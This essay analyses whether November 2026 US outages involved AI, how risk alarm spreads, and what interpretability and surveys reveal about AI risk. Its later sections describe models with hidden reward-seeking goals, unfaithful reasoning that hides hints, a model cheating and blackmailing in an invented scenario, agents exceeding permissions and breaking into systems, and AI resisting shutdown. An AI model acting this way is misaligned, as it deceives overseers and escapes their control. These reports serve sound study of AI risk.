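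Rasmussen also began its survey almost two weeks before the FAA's final analysis. By then, Microsoft and Chase had blamed software bugs and officials had denied that there was an attack, but the NSA had explained nothing. People who believed in an attack at that point had to doubt statements from companies and a government that many Americans distrust, but they did not have to reject a finished investigation. A pollster could repeat the question now to find out how many people the FAA's findings have persuaded.

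More knowledge of AI would hardly have helped these respondents, because the relevant facts were about a fibre-optic line in Arkansas. On November 13, even the technician who connected the line didn't know it was faulty.

The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,623 US citizens from November 20 to 23. In YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), 65% were worried about major cyberattacks on American computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. These answers concern cyberattacks in general, so a person could be worried and still accept that a router had stopped the flights. Two-thirds also thought major technology outages had recently been more frequent than usual, which outage records can help to check.

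### How often chance produces a bad week

Grant and Hoffman-Andrews wrote in *Outage Chaos* (2026) that outages were nothing new, and asked why so many big ones seemed to be happening at once. Chance alone produces weeks with several big outages more often than most people would guess.

Walker's figures come from Downdetector, a service that collects reports of problems from users. The United States typically has five major outages in 30 days, or about 1.17 a week. If they are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance of exactly *k* outages in a given week follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

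P(k) = e^(−1.17) × 1.17^k ÷ k!

This gives a 31% chance of no major outages in a given week, 36% of one, 21% of two and about 11% of three or more. Weeks with three or more should therefore happen about six times a year without any attacker or common cause.

The calculation makes three assumptions that aren't quite true, which are that outages don't affect each other, that their rate is steady and that someone chose the week in advance. Many organisations rent computers from the same few companies or install updates on the same days, so real outages probably cluster more than independent ones would. People also notice a bad week after it happens rather than choosing one in advance, and the chance that at least one of four consecutive weeks has three or more major outages is about 38%.

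Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the US in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, two fewer than usual. Reports can be high when outages are few because a failure at a company as big as Microsoft can lead an enormous number of people to report it. The public was therefore right that it had been an unusually bad week, though major outages had been rarer than normal over the month. The counts end on November 16, so they leave out the failures at Apple and the NSA.

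The rate of five every 30 days covers only major outages, but the six failures in the table include a short delay at one airline and the failure of a network that only NSA staff use. In a quieter month, few people would have heard of either. Counting all six against that rate makes coincidence look much less likely, because a week with six or more would come about once in 15 years. If failures at least as large as those two happen 20 times in 30 days, a number chosen only for illustration, about one week in three would have six or more.

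A cluster of outages should still make an attack seem somewhat more likely. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance of a coordinated attack in any given week, and that such an attack would certainly cause at least three major outages. After a week with three, Bayes' rule raises that 1% to about 8%, which is high enough to justify asking questions but too low to justify believing there was an attack. The figure should fall once the affected organisations have given credible separate causes.

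The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people generally "interpret coincidences as conspiracies". PBS News' *Why do people believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026) attributes the connections people drew partly to how brains work and partly to social media platforms.

### How alarm grows as it spreads

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some fairly small accidents cause great public alarm while larger dangers attract little attention. Most people learn about an accident from officials, journalists and friends rather than experiencing it directly. Each source passes on some details, leaves out others and adds an interpretation, which can increase or reduce the alarm.

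Kasperson and colleagues thought four features of the information were important: how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Information about the November outages scored high on all four. Millions of people had noticed the failures themselves. Social media users insisted that there had been an attack, even though officials denied it. The comedy show *Saturday Night Live* opened with a sketch about a CIA meeting in which the FAA and Microsoft failures were the punchline. News reports called the FAA's order the longest nationwide ground stop since the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. The comparison was accurate, but it could remind readers of an attack while they were trying to work out whether this was one.

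Unrelated news added to the impression. PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions several other events from the same Friday, including a bomb someone left near an ethanol plant in Ohio and a cruise ship that overturned in New Orleans after a tanker hit it. These events are not evidence about whether Microsoft's servers were under attack, but a person who reads about all of them in one evening may well feel that the country is falling apart.

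The framework also covers the consequences of people's reactions, which Kasperson and colleagues compared to ripples from a stone dropped in water. After the FAA outage, shoppers bought generators, Congress held hearings, and the FAA paused installations of Juniper Networks routers. Some of these effects were useful, since the public heard the FAA's findings at one of the hearings. Amplified alarm is not always exaggerated, and alarm can also be too weak, as it was during the Horizon scandal and while the first break-ins by AI agents went unnoticed.

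This framework is easier to apply after an event than to use for prediction. If the outages had caused no alarm, a researcher could have explained this by citing the quick official denials and the president's lack of concern. Like the psychometric model, the framework can't show whether people overreacted.

A prediction published the month before helps explain why so many people thought of AI. In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were preparing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, which they expected within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026) objected in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it. About five weeks later, some Americans couldn't complete bank transactions or open their email. Those who had read the prediction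 already had an explanation in mind, although the real failures were shorter and had other causes.

### The French refrigerators

The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 shows how people can connect an event with AI on very little evidence. Unlike the November outages, it was a cyberattack. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* that attackers remotely switched on the defrost function of refrigerators, which spoiled fresh food. They hit about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 belonging to Coopérative U. The attackers targeted older versions of software from Danfoss, the Danish company that made the refrigerators' controllers.

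Eleven days later Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that AI agents "may have" facilitated the attacks. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, followed the link Marcus gave as support and found a Wikipedia page that did not mention AI agents. Lawson also quoted a Politico report in which security experts said the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices their owners had needlessly exposed to the internet.

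Lawson, who has studied the rhetoric of American cybersecurity debates, identified several techniques in Marcus's post. One is conflation, which combines separate problems into a single larger threat. Marcus listed the refrigerators with AI agents accessing bank accounts, a Latin American "cybercartel" and fake videos. Each may be a real problem, but they need different solutions, and listing them together doesn't strengthen the evidence for any of them.

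Another is strategic ambiguity, where a writer stays vague enough for readers to draw the conclusion themselves. The phrase "may have been facilitated by agents" is almost impossible to refute because it commits the writer to so little, but a worried reader may remember only that AI agents attacked some supermarkets. Lawson also criticises determinism, by which he means presenting future harm as certain.

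He calls the remaining technique appropriation, which means using the fear caused by one kind of event to warn about another. In his example, the Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the French attack involved AI, then quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Chandrasekaran thought the attack might have come from an AI company's experiment, like OpenAI's breach of the Australian health website, and said people should expect more such attacks because of AI.

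Lawson is right that none of this was evidence of AI involvement. But he is a little too harsh on Chandrasekaran, whose suggestion was not far-fetched. OpenAI had taken about two months to notice its Australian breach, so in October nobody outside the AI companies could have ruled out a similar accident. The suggestion was still weak, because the attackers had set off defrosting at hundreds of shops, which looks more like deliberate sabotage than an agent going too far on a research task.

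Lawson's word "tactics" also implies that writers create these impressions deliberately, which their texts alone can't prove. A journalist who doesn't know whether AI was involved, but knows that readers are wondering, might write the same cautious sentence without meaning to frighten anyone, though the effect on readers may be much the same.

People who had followed the French story had just learned that strangers could spoil food in hundreds of shops at once, so they could reasonably have suspected hackers when American systems failed a month later. Hardly any evidence supported the further step of suspecting an AI agent.

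### Whether AI played an indirect part

"AI caused the outages" can mean that an AI agent attacked the systems, that hackers used AI to attack them, or that engineers installed faulty code written by AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, thought AI appeared to have caused the outages less directly, because companies and government agencies were rushing to repair, or patch, their software, often all at once. They have to hurry because AI models can find weaknesses in enormous numbers of systems very quickly.

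There is good evidence of the pressure to patch faster. Google fixed 433 bugs in one update of its Chrome browser in 2026, compared with 11 in a similar update the year before, according to Stone and colleagues. In June the NSA and its partner agencies in other English-speaking countries urged organisations to patch faster, because AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. Every patch changes a working system and can break something, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Companies that change their software more often and test each change less are likely to have more outages.

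Walker adds that engineers now write code faster with AI, which leaves reviewers with more to check. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told her that organisations were cutting out tests and safeguards as they tried to run complex systems faster and more cheaply.

The evidence that any of this caused the November failures is much weaker. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told Stone and colleagues that nothing in the public record pointed to rushed security updates. Fong-Jones thought the outages had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". Walker writes that organisations had attributed most of the outages to software patching, but none of the four causes stated in the same article is a patch.

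The individual cases also give Warner little support. The FAA's failure began with a physical router that technicians had been trying to install since October, as part of a change from copper to fibre. Microsoft's bug was months old, so a patch from that week did not introduce it, although a hurried change earlier in the year could have. Chase and United gave too little detail to judge. Apple is the best candidate because its trouble followed an internal update, but that update may have had nothing to do with security. AI could therefore have played an indirect role in some of these failures, but there is no evidence that it did in any of them, and it very probably did not in the FAA's, which did the most visible damage.

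Warner could still be right about later outages. If hurried patching is making systems less reliable, major outages should become more frequent over the next year or two, and more of them should begin within hours of a security update. The organisations that have sped up patching the most should see the largest increase. Downdetector counted three major outages in 30 days, compared with the usual five, so there is no sign of an increase yet, but one month is too short to settle the question.

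## What experts themselves understand, and how much fear that justifies

Investigators traced the air traffic failure of November 2026 to a router and a fibre-optic line in Arkansas. Nobody can yet trace an AI model's action to its causes with that precision. Laypeople who find this alarming are right that the limit exists, and specialists can't remove the worry just by explaining how chatbots work.

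### Building, testing and explaining a model

Engineers know almost everything about how they build a model, and with enough money they could repeat the process. They know less about what the finished model will do, which they learn mainly by testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on two years of research on more than 30 of the most advanced systems. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they are much worse at ruling out rare behaviour. If an agent exceeds its permissions in three of every 10,000 runs on average, testers who run it 10,000 times still have about a 5% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate, an agent carrying out a million tasks a day would exceed its permissions about 300 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

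Explaining why a model took a particular action is harder still. An engineer can repeat the calculation and record every number in it, which no one can do with a human brain. But the record contains billions of unlabeled numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent.

### What interpretability can explain so far

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced short answers. They used a method with three steps:

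1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. It had millions of components, many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active components affected each other and the next word.
3. They altered the matching patterns in the original model to check that its answer changed as they expected.

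When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first instead of repeating a memorised answer.

The researchers also found that the model explained its own arithmetic incorrectly. It added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

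Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic wrote that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions when it broke into real systems. At three hours per action, one person working full time would need almost three years to analyse them, and each action depended on far more text than the prompts in the study contained.

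Investigators therefore often rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute examined how supervision might weaken. The institute then reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor.

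Partial explanations can still be useful. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic judge used in training, even when users would not want the result. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's numbers and its training data all found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams got some of their evidence from the training data, so interpretability alone does not explain their success.

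In 2026 Anthropic researchers identified patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotions such as desperation. When they strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to blackmail someone in an invented scenario. The experiment shows that the pattern can affect behaviour, but not that the model feels anything or that desperation caused any of the year's break-ins.

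Progress has not been steady. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team found that a popular interpretability tool was worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave the tool lower priority. Finding a pattern that drives deception would tell researchers something important, but failing to find one doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the pattern may be in the large part of the calculation that they can't yet read.

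### Where experts and the public differ

Despite these limits, people who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than everyone else. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024. The table combines figures from that study with those in Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

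| View of AI (predictions are for the next 20 years) | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the United States | 56% | 17% |
| Good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Good for the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| Will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| Will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
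| Will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Highly concerned that AI will give people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

Experts and the public were about equally worried about false information, and 56% of experts and about six in ten adults were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers.

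Something besides technical knowledge must account for much of the experts' greater optimism about AI. Pew found its experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, and people seldom build a career on a technology they dislike. Among these experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. That 27-point gap, among people who all work on AI, is more than two-thirds as large as the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

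Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from the university's institute for human-centred AI, repeats the 73% and 23% figures for jobs from Pew's 2024 surveys, so it doesn't independently confirm Pew's result. The review also covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts and the public. The public's forecasts of what AI will be able to do matched the experts' only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

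Americans tend to expect less capable AI than experts do, but more harm from it. If people feared AI mainly because they overestimated its abilities, they would expect more capable AI than experts do.

### Optimism about jobs and estimates of catastrophe

An expert can think that AI will probably improve most people's work and also that it has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well and still make a will in case it doesn't.

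Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found that 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents were thus optimists who took catastrophe seriously.

One version of the question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

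The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers answered it before AI agents were in wide use. Their forecasts also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

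Newer studies use more precise definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the organisers of LEAP, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, well above the public's median of 35%. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

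That result seems to contradict Pew's, in which the public was more likely to expect major harm. But Pew didn't define "major harm", and respondents may have imagined something much worse than 50 deaths. Pew also counted people who thought harm was likely, while LEAP asked each person for a probability. The surveys also used different groups of experts and were nearly two years apart.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or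 designing weapons. That estimate fell to about 12% with practical, affordable precautions.

These figures sound terrifying, partly because the study defined catastrophe broadly. The definition included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The 18 figures can't simply be combined, because the overall risk depends on how the individual risks are related. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if a single disaster would count under all 18 headings. Saeri and colleagues warned that the risks are probably linked, and described the figures as averages of expert belief rather than measured frequencies.

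| Source | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power, no date | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
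| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dead within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% (median) |

"Slow" progress here means AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and "rapid" means it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Experts' disagreement about the danger may therefore be mostly about how quickly AI will improve.

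The last two estimates suggest how much fear for one's own life might be reasonable. Spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, a 10% risk is about 0.14% a year. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, each person's chance of dying in it would be about one in 7,000 a year, close to an American's chance of dying on the roads. With slow progress, that chance would be about one in 37,000. Most people travel by car without much fear, so these estimates hardly justify living in terror, but they do justify a great deal of public effort. Governments already work hard to prevent road deaths, and a catastrophe of this size would kill about 800 million people at once.

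But experts disagree much more than the medians suggest. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The gap remained after participants had studied the question for dozens of hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't be the main reason for it.

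No calculation can settle who is right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the chance of such a catastrophe and no past case to learn from. The estimates are informed opinions, which give better grounds for paying attention to the danger than for believing any particular probability.

### Experts who haven't studied the danger

Someone can be an expert on AI without having studied how it might cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, two-thirds of them academics. He asked about concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. An AI system meant to cure a disease and one meant to make money could both have reason to avoid being switched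 off, because neither could reach its goal afterwards.

Only 21% of respondents knew this concept well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew less about such ideas were also less worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

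The experts who knew least about the subject were the least concerned, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear came from ignorance, as is popularly believed. But the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each group could say the other lacked relevant knowledge.

The relationship is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the differences in that belief. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

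Cause and effect are unclear too, because fear may have led some respondents to learn the vocabulary. Knowing more of the vocabulary also doesn't show that the fear is justified, just as astrologers knowing more astrological terms than astronomers is no evidence for astrology. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Still, a machine learning researcher who dismisses the danger without knowing the main arguments for it is a poor authority on it, however good their other work is.

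### Is ignorance a reason for caution?

Nobody can calculate what an AI model will do in an untested situation the way engineers can use their understanding of steel to calculate how much weight a bridge will bear. Many people who want slower development think this is reason enough to wait, because they believe the worst mistakes could be irreversible.

A simple calculation shows when that argument works. Suppose a new model has a chance *p* of being dangerous. It would bring a benefit *B* if it is safe and cause a loss *L* if it isn't. The company can release it now, or first pay a cost *c* for research that reveals which kind of model it is, then release it only if it is safe. The average results are:

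release now = (1 − p) × B − p × L

research first = (1 − p) × B − c

Doing the research first is better whenever the chance of danger (*p*) times the possible loss (*L*) is greater than the cost of the research (*c*). If the possible loss is 200 times the cost of the research, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%, so the company doesn't need to think the model is probably dangerous to justify waiting.

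This depends on the research giving an answer. If the company learned nothing from a year of study, it would have lost a year and still face the same decision. Ignorance is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it or gives people time to prepare for the harm. Better interpretability would strengthen the case for waiting, because researchers could learn more from each month of delay.

Waiting may also do great harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict rule against taking uncertain risks would forbid everything, including the precautions themselves. If AI improves medical care, as most of the experts Pew surveyed expect, some patients will die because of a delay. People who dislike unknown odds may still prefer to wait, even though waiting is also risky.

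Sceptics object, more basically, that ignorance supports no particular fear. If people knew nothing about why a model acts, they would have no more reason to expect it to attack them than to expect it to refuse to work. People also already rely on things they don't fully understand. Doctors use general anaesthetics every day although scientists still dispute exactly how these drugs cause unconsciousness, and passengers trust pilots whose brains they can't inspect.

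One reply is that doctors have given the same anaesthetics to millions of people and recorded what happened, while companies replace their AI models every few months. The reply also points out that people understand pilots' motives fairly well because pilots are human. This is a good reply, but it partly concedes the objection because it relies on what we know about drugs, pilots and AI models.

People who don't understand a system should consider a wider range of outcomes, but they need evidence to decide which are likely. Some fears about AI have such evidence. Agents have broken into real systems, and one found another way in after a website refused its request. Instrumental convergence gives a theoretical reason to expect more capable systems to resist control, though how far it applies to real models is disputed. There is much less evidence that AI models secretly hate people. Knowing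 only that experts can't fully explain a model is a reason to want more testing and tighter permissions, but not yet a reason to expect extinction.

### A wrong belief about one event

People who thought an AI agent stopped American flights on November 13 were wrong, but the router in Arkansas does not rule out AI causing such a failure one day. When LEAP's forecasters considered how AI might cause a major harm event, they most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which is the kind of event people suspected in November.

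Anyone who counted the outage as evidence should still revise their worry when they learn its true cause. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a serious infrastructure failure within ten years. She hears that an agent has grounded thousands of flights and raises her estimate to 40%. When she learns that the router was the cause, she should return to about 20%. Staying at 40% would mean still counting an AI failure that didn't happen, while dropping to zero would mean treating one false rumour as proof that the danger is imaginary.

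A fair way to tell these cases apart is to ask people what evidence they have besides the November outages. The agent that got into the Medicare website is a real reason for concern, even for someone who can't explain how a language model works, but another rumour is not.
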